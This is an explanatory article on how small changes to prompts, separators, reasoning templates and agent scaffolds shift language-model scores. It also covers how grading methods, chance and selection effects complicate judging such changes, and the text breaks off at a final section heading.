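# How small changes to prompts and agent scaffolds alter what language models conclude, and why such changes are hard to validate

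## Prompts, scaffolds and how a revision is tested

Prompt sensitivity is a language model's tendency to answer the same question differently when its wording, layout or surrounding text changes. A typo or an extra space can change the answer. This tendency matters more in agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, because other software supplies much of the text the model receives.

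Developers change that text all the time. They add a sentence to the instructions, ask for a plan before the answer or give the program a memory, then run some tests and keep or discard the change. Sometimes the program does this work itself. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that edit the software around the model and use records of earlier runs to decide which edits to keep and which to undo. Here, a *revision* means any such change that leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, as they were. When do the tests justify keeping a revision?

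### One agent, one short task

A language model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) by repeatedly producing the next one and adding it to the sequence. Chat models do the same thing, although the chat window hides it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that the software turns the whole conversation into a single sequence, with special tokens marking where each speaker begins. Two models built from the same base may expect different markers, and a model that receives the wrong ones performs drastically worse. So separators, headings and blank lines are part of the input, just as the question is. The *prompt* is the text that people or software give the model, and the *context* is everything in the sequence at a given moment, including what the model has written so far.

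Suppose that someone asks an agent in what year the architect of a certain town hall was born. The developer has put a *system prompt* before the question. This is a standing instruction for every task, in this case to use an encyclopaedia and to answer with a year only. One such line can noticeably change a reply. In Hugging Face's example, a system prompt with an instruction to write in the style of a pirate leads the model to use "Matey" and "me hearties" in its reply to a question about eating helicopters. The developer has also added two *few-shot examples*, which are sample questions with worked solutions, and a *reasoning template*, which is a standing instruction on how to reason or lay out an answer. Here the template is an instruction to write a line on what is still missing before each action.

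The loop that now starts comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave a model three commands for using Wikipedia: search for an entry, look up a string within it, and finish with an answer. The model first writes a thought (it needs the architect's name) and then a tool call (a search for the town hall). The model cannot run the search itself, so the surrounding software recognises the line as a command, fetches the first five sentences of the entry, pastes them into the context as an observation and calls the model again on the longer text. The model writes a second thought (the entry names the architect, so it should look her up) and a second search, and the next observation contains her year of birth. The model then writes the finishing command with the year in it, and the software stops the loop and passes the answer on.

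In the notation of Yao and colleagues, with o for observations and a for actions, the context at step t is

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

and a thought simply joins the end of it. Thoughts change nothing in the encyclopaedia. They change what the model reads at the next step, and this is how a phrase in a reasoning template can reach the final answer: a different first thought may lead to a different search, that search to five different sentences, and those to a different year.

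An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, which is the software and standing instructions that build the model's context, give it tools, keep its memory and decide when it stops. Many sources call the scaffold a "harness". Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed public results of agents under different scaffolds, also count majority votes over several attempts, steps of self-criticism and calls to other models as part of it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, keeps its memory when the context is nearly full. The model summarises the history, and work continues from the summary and the five files it used most recently. Rewording the instruction for writing summaries therefore changes the text that every later step starts from. A test of an agent always tests the model and the scaffold together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying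 evals for AI agents* includes this point in its definitions.

### Which changes ought to have no effect

*Meaning-preserving changes* to a prompt, such as replacing a colon with a dash or paraphrasing the question, leave the task the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual reason for expecting the same answer: a model that reasons over content should be unaffected by rewording, so a changed answer suggests reliance on surface form. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as meaning-preserving if it keeps the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it.

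That condition concerns the change alone, as *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes explicit. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the model's behaviour whether an edit was harmless, and have to check the edit separately. *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates such edits, used a second language model to judge 313 pairs of texts. The judge found the same meaning in every pair that differed only in formatting, but in only 74% of those with word-level edits. Romanou and colleagues checked whether the crucial information had survived, and found that it had in 99.8% of cases. That condition is easier to meet, because a sentence can change in meaning and still contain everything the answer requires. Without some such check, researchers may blame the model for a failure caused by a garbled question.

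Adding a search tool, a document or a memory differs from rewording a prompt because it can give the model new information. Guo and colleagues describe prompt wording as addressing how to ask, which cannot supply missing knowledge. If the town-hall agent loses its encyclopaedia, its score should fall, and that drop would not be a sign of fragility. Reasoning templates fall between these two kinds of change. "Plan first" contains no fact about architects, but it asks for different work, and people write such instructions because they expect an effect. A ten-point swing from a template may be good design, whereas the same swing from a colon means that something is wrong with either the model or the way the test grades its answers.

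Researchers disagree about how much of this persists in strong models. Anthropic suggests in its guide to context that exact formatting probably matters less as models improve, but Romanou and colleagues still measured losses in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Scores, rankings and single decisions

Testers usually measure a revision by a score, most often the *pass rate*, the share of tasks that the agent completes. But people also use scores to rank models, and a revision can change the ranking while barely changing the average score. If a new scaffold raises every model's score by five points, the ranking does not change. Gundlach and colleagues found one benchmark where a specialised scaffold helped all the models, and another where switching scaffolds improved some and hurt others. On the second benchmark, which model ranks first depends partly on the scaffold the tester chose.

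Neither number tells a person whose insurance claim a model has refused whether a paraphrase would have got it accepted. That is a question about one decision. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) defines a *flip* as a problem that the model solves in the original wording and fails in an equivalent one. Averages can hide flips completely. Take 100 tasks of which an agent passes 50, and a revision after which it again passes 50, with ten old failures now passes and ten old passes now failures. The score has not moved, and a fifth of the outcomes have changed. (The definition in *Fragile Reasoning* would register only the ten that went from right to wrong.)

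### How far chance alone moves a pass rate

Before reading anything into a difference between two pass rates, one needs to know how large a difference chance produces. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The developer wants the pass rate on the pool and has only the pass rate on the draw. The *standard error* measures how far the second typically strays from the first. A task with probability p of a pass, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1−p); averaging n independent tasks divides the variance by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

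SE = sqrt(p(1−p)/n).

With 100 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is sqrt(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on 100 true-or-false questions, a model that gets 52 right is not reliably better than one that gets 50. The formula understates the error when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. When Miller accounted for this grouping in one reading test, the standard error was three times as large as the formula gave.

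Wang separates two sources of this error: the choice of questions, and the fact that a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the second by running each agent ten times, unchanged, on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero in theory removes chance from the choice of each token, but the runs still differed because of rounding and the way servers batch their work. One agent's scores at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these early differences affected what followed, as the changed phrase does in the town-hall example.

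Averaging over several runs reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but not the error from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run-to-run variation, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the remaining error.

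An easier way to make a test more sensitive is a *paired comparison*, which runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where their results differ. If the old version passes 50 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 58, treating the scores as unrelated gives a standard error of about 7 points for the difference, so the 8-point gain means little. But if the new version fixed nine failures and broke one task that used to pass, the result is fair evidence of an improvement, because a revision with no real effect would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The same pass rates could also come from 26 fixes and 18 new failures, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly 30% of the time, so judging the gain requires the task-by-task results.

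Pairing works because two versions of one system tend to find the same tasks hard, so subtracting one result from the other removes most of the variation in difficulty. It does not remove variation between runs. To account for that, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If the gap between two samples from the old version is as large as the new version's lead over the old, that lead is not evidence of an improvement.

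### Parts that depend on each other

To find out which parts of a scaffold improve its results, developers commonly use *ablation*, which means removing or adding one part and running the test again. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of how to evaluate such systems, that improvements in one layer often fail to show up in the final result. An earlier ablation by Yao and colleagues had mixed results. When they removed the tool calls and observations from their prompts and left the reasoning, accuracy rose from 27.4% to 29.4% on one set of questions and fell from 60.9% to 56.3% on another.

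What an ablation finds depends also on which other parts are present. Here are invented pass rates, in percent, for an agent with and without a planning instruction and a memory:

| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| No planning instruction | 40 | 46 |
| Planning instruction | 50 | 44 |

The planning instruction adds 10 points without the memory and subtracts 2 with it. Its *main effect* is the average of the two, (10 − 2)/2 = +4. The *interaction* is the difference between them, −2 − 10 = −12. Calculating it from the memory's effects gives the same result, since the memory adds 6 points without planning and subtracts 6 with it. If the effects were additive, the agent with both parts would score 40 + 10 + 6 = 56, but it scores 44. This is also a *sign flip*, because the planning instruction helps in one configuration and hurts in the other. The memory's effect flips sign too, and its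 main effect is exactly zero even though adding it changes the score by 6 points in either case.

A developer who adds planning to the bare agent will keep it, while one who removes planning from the full agent will see the score rise from 44 to 46 and leave it out. Both ablations are correct, but a full account of planning's effect requires a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of parts. *RPMS* (2026) used this design for an agent in a text-based game, testing the four combinations of two parts, written rules and a memory. Each further part doubles the number of configurations, so the five parts in *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) require 2^5, or 32.

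Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If each of the four scores in the table comes from a separate set of 100 tasks and has a standard error of about 5 points, the standard error is about 5 points for the main effect and 10 for the interaction. The interaction of −12 is then only slightly more than one standard error from zero.

### Choosing the best of several versions

Developers usually test more than one revision. Suppose a developer writes ten equally good versions of a reasoning template, and the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task with any of them. On 100 tasks, the ten scores will scatter around 50, and the highest will be about 58 on average. The developer keeps that version and believes it gained 8 points, but on new sets of 100 tasks it will still average 50.

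The remedy is to set aside *held-out tasks*, which play no part in the choice, and to score the winner on those. They can be used only once or so, because they become part of the selection as soon as their results influence the next choice. Gundlach and colleagues worry that the scaffolds in their own data, when built for a particular benchmark, may fit its tasks too closely and do worse elsewhere. Held-out tasks should also not replace regression tests, which Anthropic's guide to evaluation describes as tasks that the agent already handles and should pass nearly every time. Regression tests are meant to show what a revision has broken.

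This problem grows with the number of candidates, which matters most when the system proposes its own revisions, since nobody has to write them by hand. Among a hundred equally good versions, the luckiest would score about 62.

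## Separators, spacing and paraphrase: large swings in accuracy, and how much of them comes from grading

Researchers have measured gaps of more than 70 percentage points between prompts that differ only in punctuation or spacing. They have also seen large gaps shrink to a point or two when they changed the grading method. So to judge how much a harmless edit matters, readers need to know both the scores and how the tester decided which answers were right.

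### Varying a format without varying its meaning

A fair test needs many formats that an ordinary user might have chosen and that all mean the same thing. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, generated them with a small grammar. Its basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text:

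f(d) s [text],

where d is the descriptor, f sets its capitals and s is the separator. A format joins the fields X_1 to X_n with a string c, which may be a newline or a pair of vertical bars:

X_1 c X_2 c … c X_n.

Lists of options work the same way, but also have a numbering style (A and B, or I and II) and a wrapper (round brackets, square brackets and so on).

Two formats count as equivalent when they have the same fields in the same order with the same descriptors. The grammar can change capitals, separators, spaces and numbering, but not the wording. A few extra rules keep the results natural. For example, if the fields of a prompt share one line, the separators inside them can't contain a line break. When the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction above them changes to match. The few-shot examples and their order stay fixed, so only the format differs.

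### Two ways of grading

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks, of which 19 were multiple-choice and the rest were classification with a fixed set of labels. They graded in two ways, both common in later work.

*Log-likelihood scoring*, which they call probability ranking, never lets the model write. The software attaches each permitted answer to the prompt in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y this is

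log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

and the answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. *Rigid answer matching* does let the model write, and then compares the text with the key by a fixed rule. Sclar and colleagues required the reply to begin with the expected answer, ignoring capitals and spacing.

One of their tasks is to identify whether the stereotype in a short passage concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Here are two equivalent formats for it, with the accuracy under each grading method.

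| | With colons | Without colons |
|---|---|---|
| First line of the prompt | `passage:`[text] | `passage` [text] |
| Second line | `answer:` | `answer` |
| Log-likelihood scoring | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Rigid matching | 61.2% | 33.2% |

Removing two colons raises the score by 78 points on one measure and lowers it by 28 on the other. Sclar and colleagues report the two comparisons separately and do not state that the model and the number of examples were the same, so the choice of measure may not be the only cause of the reversal. The 4.3% is also odd, since random guessing among four labels would get about 25%. A model scores that low only if it consistently favours wrong labels, for example by ranking one rare label first nearly every time.

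### How large the spread is

The *spread* is the highest score minus the lowest among the formats tested. With ten random formats for each task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. The largest gap Sclar and colleagues highlight was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

Part of the median spread is due to chance. Even ten equally good formats with a true accuracy of 50% would show an average spread of up to about 5 points on 1,000 questions. Chance alone would not produce a spread of 15 points, let alone 76. Testing only ten formats can also understate the spread. Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing ten more would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of the tasks.

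Testing 320 formats in full on a task with 2,500 questions takes 800,000 evaluations. The search tool FormatSpread uses a method called Thompson sampling to reduce that number. It keeps a probability distribution for the accuracy of each format, centred at the start on the score of the original format. It draws a value at random from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on another batch of questions, updates that format's distribution and repeats. Formats that do badly are soon no longer chosen, so most of the evaluations go to the promising ones. FormatSpread uses half of its evaluations to find the best format and the other half to find the worst, starting the second search from the results collected in the first. In this example, it came within 2 points of the true spread between the best and worst formats with 5% of the 800,000 evaluations.

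Sclar and colleagues found that a simpler search, which changes one element at a time and keeps whatever helps, has little chance of working. They took a format, changed one element, then changed another, and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did so in 32.4% of the multiple-choice cases and 33.6% of the others, while three scores in random order would do so 33.3% of the time. A developer who improves a prompt with a new separator therefore learns almost nothing about whether the next small change will raise or lower accuracy.

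The effect persisted in a large model, LLaMA-2-70B, which had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 over 320 formats. Adding examples to the prompt hardly helped. A quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29.2 points with one example, and at least 31.0 with five. Falcon-7B still had large spreads after instruction tuning (further training on instructions paired with good replies). GPT-3.5 was steadier, with a median spread of 6.4 points, also over 320 formats, though its worst task still varied by 56.2. Sclar and colleagues could grade GPT-3.5 only by rigid matching, which had widened the median spread in the other models to between 12 and 28 points, so lenient grading does not explain why GPT-3.5 was steadier.

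The same study also tested whether some formats are better regardless of the model. If one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This is a problem for anyone who compares models using a single fixed format. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format reversed the order by at least as much. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

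### One character between the examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between one few-shot example and the next, leaving the layout of the questions unchanged. They tried a newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols, mainly on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. The spreads, in percentage points, were as follows.

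| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

The title fits MMLU better than ARC-Challenge, where accuracy varied by less than 6 points for three of the four models. Some of the large spreads also depend on one or two unusual characters. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark between the examples and 48.9% with a colon, but between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 characters. Gemma-2-9B scored 65.0% on CommonsenseQA with a question mark and between 79.0% and 81.4% with every other character. Because a spread is calculated from only the highest and lowest scores, it reflects the worst possible choice and is a poor guide to the effect of a typical one. Few people would separate examples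 with a question mark. The newline, which most would use, was among the better choices for nearly every model, and Su and colleagues recommend it along with the exclamation mark.

Su and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a line in the prompt that tells the model which character separates the examples. It raised average accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by between 1.5 and 27.9 points. They describe this as a gain in robustness, but a higher average doesn't imply a smaller spread, and in their tables the line narrowed the spread in only five of the nine cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, it nearly doubled the average but widened the spread from 29 points to 46.

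The second remedy was to fine-tune a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on data with randomly varied separators. Su and colleagues report that this did not help, but there was little sensitivity to remove. The model's MMLU scores for all 30 characters lay within 1.2 points of one another after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and within 2.3 points after fine-tuning with varied separators. Su and colleagues give no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so the ordinary training may have removed the sensitivity, or the model may never have had much.

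### Which model comes first

Paraphrases can also change models' scores and rankings, as Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* when they gave models many differently worded instructions for each task. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reports that the experiment covered more than 6.5 million instances, from 20 models and 39 tasks.

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that how to combine a model's scores across prompts should depend on the purpose. To measure how well a model handles whatever users type, they recommend averaging over a large collection of prompts. Developers choosing a model for a product should instead compare each model's score on its best prompt, because the product will use a prompt that suits the model.

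These rules help in assessing the most striking claim of Su and colleagues, that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Among the three smaller models in their MMLU figures, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma-2-9B with the other five. Llama-3.1-8B leads only if the models get different characters, for example a newline for Llama, a hash sign for Qwen and a question mark for Gemma. Qwen ranks first, Gemma second and Llama third, both on average across the characters and when each model gets its best one. The ranking is therefore less arbitrary than the claim suggests, although a test that used only a semicolon would wrongly put Gemma first.

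### The case for an artefact of grading

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the swings in accuracy earlier researchers had reported came mostly from flaws in their grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels of the options and the answer format they asked for. They graded the results by the usual fixed rules and then again with a *model as judge*. For this second grading, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the reply, and it judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

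Both of the usual scoring rules can make a model appear sensitive to the prompt when its knowledge has not changed. One template tells the model to reply with "I have chosen option", followed by its choice, so a model that follows the instruction starts with "I". If the scoring software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point, all four are low, and an irrelevant preference for one letter may determine the recorded answer. If the template instead ends with "Response:" and lets the model give the letter immediately, the same software may produce a sensible result.

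Rigid matching can also give a correct answer only partial credit. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the fixed rule measures how many words the reply shares with the key. If the key is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so the reply gets half marks. A template that makes a model spell out its numbers will lower its score on such questions.

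On ARC-Challenge, log-likelihood scoring gave Gemma-2-9B anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points under the judge, but that must be a mistake, because twelve scores with so small a standard deviation cannot span more than about 2.5 points.) The average score was also higher with the judge, which suggests that log-likelihood scoring had been missing correct answers.

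To compare rankings, they ranked the models under every template and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of templates:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_k² / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of models and d_k is the number of places by which model k moves. Identical rankings give 1. With four models the formula reduces to 1 − Σ d_k²/10, so swapping two neighbours costs 0.2. The averages over all pairs of templates were:

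| Benchmark | Models | Fixed rule | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1-8B and three closed models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH is a useful control because its fixed grading rule simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it accepts a correct answer in almost any form. Accuracy hardly changed with the prompt under either this rule or the judge, so a careful rule can evidently do what a judge does.

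### What better grading leaves unexplained

This is strong evidence that bad grading can produce large swings, but it does not show that bad grading produced all the swings in earlier work. Bad grading is a more plausible explanation for some of those earlier results than for others.

The experiment on single characters is quite vulnerable to grading errors. Su and colleagues scored the open models by log-likelihood. For GPT-4o, the standard search pattern failed to parse the replies, so they wrote their own, which looks for a letter in certain positions. This pattern may have missed some correct answers, which would explain part of GPT-4o's collapse in accuracy with the question mark. The scores are also suspiciously low overall. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% and Gemma-2-9B 61% in the tests of Su and colleagues, but 83% and 90% under the judge of Hua and colleagues. The prompts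 differed as well, so grading may not account for the whole gap, but a test that scores the same models some 30 or 40 points lower is probably measuring something besides their knowledge of science.

Grading explains only part of what Su and colleagues found. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a key in a list, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. In the model's internal attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of the input affects the output, the right key scored 25% higher with a newline than with a space. Grading cannot cause that difference, so the separator clearly changed how the model processed the prompt, though this does not prove that the extra attention produced the better answers.

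It is harder to tell how much of the spread in FormatSpread comes from grading. The few-shot examples show the model that a bare label follows the word "answer", which makes it less likely to begin with a sentence of its own. Rigid matching still caused some of the spread, since Sclar and colleagues found that formats with low accuracy also tended to produce fewer valid answers, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.96 depending on the model. But log-likelihood scoring allows only valid answers, and it still produced the 78-point gap in the stereotype task. Hua and colleagues regraded none of these runs, but they did test Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat version of one of the models in FormatSpread. Grading with the judge cut its standard deviation across paraphrases from 14.1 points to 1.8, so steady results are not limited to newer models.

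Sadrieh makes the opposite objection, that log-likelihood scoring can hide sensitivity. The correct option only has to stay slightly more likely than the others, even if the text that the model would write changes completely, including whether it follows the instruction. The two criticisms are compatible, because log-likelihood scoring can pick up noise when the template invites a sentence before the answer. When the options are fixed and one is much more likely than the rest, it can also miss a change that users would notice.

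How strictly to grade an answer also depends on whether a person or a scaffold will use it. A person loses nothing by getting "fifty years" instead of "50 years", but a scaffold may require an exact format. The software around the town-hall agent stops its loop only when the model gives a finishing command in a set form. If a new separator leads the model to phrase that command differently, the loop continues and the agent fails, even though a judge would pass the reply. Rigid matching is therefore sometimes the more realistic test for a developer of agents.

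Some sensitivity to the prompt template remained in Hua and colleagues' results after the change of grader. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge's rankings of the four open models under different templates had a correlation of only 0.50, equivalent to two or three swaps of neighbouring models between one template and another. This may be because the models' scores were close. Adding the three closed models raised the correlation to 0.90, but a high correlation is easy to get when some models are much stronger than the rest.

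The other sign comes from their human annotation check, in which three students marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the reply was correct. Hua and colleagues take the other 73%, where correctness was the same under every template, as proof of stability. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, correctness changed on 14% of the questions, though average accuracy varied by only half a point because gains and losses on individual questions cancelled out.

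### Whether the judge is sensitive too

A model that grades answers also works from a prompt, so it could add variation of its own. Hua and colleagues tested this on ARC-Challenge by replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The average scores barely moved, and the rank correlation went from 0.95 to 0.96. But when Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the questions, its measured sensitivity to the template depended on the judge. The standard deviation of its scores across templates was 2.0 points with Gemini as the judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o-mini, a fourfold difference but a small one in absolute terms.

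The judge agreed well with the annotators on questions with short, definite answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge and 0.92 over all six benchmarks together. It was 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the annotators agreed with one another only slightly better there (0.69 on a related measure). Hua and colleagues did not run the most direct test, which would be to reword the judge's own instructions. They adapted those instructions to each benchmark and otherwise kept them fixed.

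### Newer models, and training against sensitivity

Sadrieh measured how far averages conceal changes on single questions. Suppose that one template solves 60 of 100 questions and another solves 50, and that 20 questions are solvable only with the first and 10 only with the second. The templates differ by 10 points on average, which Sadrieh calls the global span. But they give different results on 30 questions, so the local span, the average gap between the best and worst template for each question, is 30 points. The share of the local span that no fixed ranking of templates can explain is

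1 − (global span / local span) = 1 − 10/30 ≈ 67%.

In tests of four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on 11 datasets, an average of 54% of the sensitivity came from particular pairings of template and question. Switching to the template with the best average cannot remove that part. The share was usually lower in the larger models, falling from 66% in Qwen3-0.6B to 41% in Qwen3-8B.

Before running these tests, Sadrieh discarded templates that nobody could answer without further information. In one of them, the model has to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is asking for, and the expected reply is "other location". Including such a template lowers every model's worst score and makes the spread look larger, however good the grader is.

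Commercial models appear to be about as susceptible to altered prompts as open ones, although they perform better on average. Romanou and colleagues found this in tests that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Changes to the surface form of the text had the largest effect. They also point out that a paraphrase written by a language model may be easier for other models, because it standardises the wording. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write their twelve templates, so users who phrase things in their own ways might produce more variation than those templates did.

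*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, reports that prompts with higher average scores also vary less in score when their style changes, and that these steadier prompts tend to contain specialist terms and explicit instructions to act. This may be partly arithmetic, since a prompt that averages 95% has little room to vary. If the pattern also holds for prompts that score well below 100%, developers would not have to choose between accuracy and robustness.

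Instead of searching for a good prompt, developers can train the model so that the choice of prompt matters less. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), which shares its code with Sadrieh's thesis, argues for training because remedies applied at the time of use have to be run again for every new task. The usual training method shows the model each exercise in several phrasings. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) extends this to question types by presenting the same item as a multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open question. Even a robust model can be expected to score somewhat differently on these versions, because a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question and almost never on an open one.

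Sadrieh studied how a model's weights change when it learns from several phrasings at once. Each phrasing pushes every trainable weight up or down a little. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and averaging the pushes lost about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh therefore replaced the simple average. One version drops the smallest 20% of each phrasing's pushes, adds up the rest to find the stronger direction for each weight, and averages only the pushes in that direction. This and a similar method nearly halved the variance of each question's score across phrasings, with little loss of accuracy. The result applies to the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, in which training changed all the weights. Plain training on several phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance.

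Sadrieh's main score, Rouge-L, counts the words that appear in the same order in a reply and the answer key. Like the rule for NarrativeQA, it gives "Fifty years" half marks. Some of the reduced variance may therefore come from models learning to phrase their answers more uniformly. That would help a scaffold that parses the answers, but it would not make the content of those answers more consistent.

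## Telling a model how to reason or lay out its answer

Developers add instructions such as "think step by step" to get better answers, but the same instruction can improve one model's answers and worsen another's.

*Chain-of-thought* prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) traces it to Wei and colleagues, who showed that it lets models solve harder problems. Kojima and colleagues then got the effect without worked examples, using only the phrase "Let's think step by step." Early gains were large. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) tested three open models on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy from 9% to 35% for Mistral-7B, from 7% to 47% for Llama2-13B and from 18% to 63% for Llama2-70B.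 A model that writes out its steps can use its partial results in later steps, which it can't do if it must reply with only a number.

### Models that already reason

Developers now train models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, and these models write out their steps without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that telling such a model to reason step by step may add nothing, or may even interfere by imposing a style on reasoning that already worked.

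Khan tested three prompts on successive OpenAI models. The first was the bare question, and the second added "Let's think step-by-step". The third called the model a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and told it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, use no outside common sense, and show all arithmetic. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o solved 88 with the first prompt, 93 with the second and 97 with the third. On GPT-5, the third prompt did worse than the second, scoring 94.00% against 96.36% on 1,317 problems.

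The lead on GPT-4o is weak evidence, because the rules fixed four problems and broke none, and a split that uneven occurs by chance one time in eight. The gap on GPT-5 is 31 problems, or nearly three standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Khan ran each prompt only once per problem, and his identifier for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, long before that model's release, so we can't be sure which model he tested. The result also doesn't show that asking GPT-5 for steps does any harm, because it concerns the extra rules.

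### One question under two templates

One problem that GPT-4o solved only with the rules is about a birthday party. Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't show up. Each bag costs $2. How much will she spend?

| | Step-by-step prompt | Prompt with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the 0.75 applies to | each guest who attends | each guest invited |
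| Number of people | 16 × 0.75 = 12 | 16 |
| Bags | 12 × 0.75 = 9 | 16 × 0.75 = 12 |
| Cost | $18 | $24 |

The right answer is $24. The two solutions differ in how they interpret "per invited guest". The figure of 0.75 already accounts for the quarter of guests who are absent, but the step-by-step solution subtracts them again. All the arithmetic after that point is correct in both solutions.

Khan attributes the better reading to the rule about using only what the problem gives. But the problem mentions the missing quarter, so the wrong solution breaks no rule. The role, another rule or chance could equally have produced the better reading, and one run of each prompt isn't enough to tell which did.

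A template can also change the evidence behind a model's answer without changing the answer. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models the same questions with instructions to answer directly, to pick out the supporting facts first, or to look for a linking fact. They multiplied a score for the answer by a score for the chosen facts, so a right answer with entirely wrong support gets zero. They report that the instructions changed which evidence the models used and how that evidence related to their answers, which measuring accuracy alone would not show.

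### Reasoning that lowers compliance

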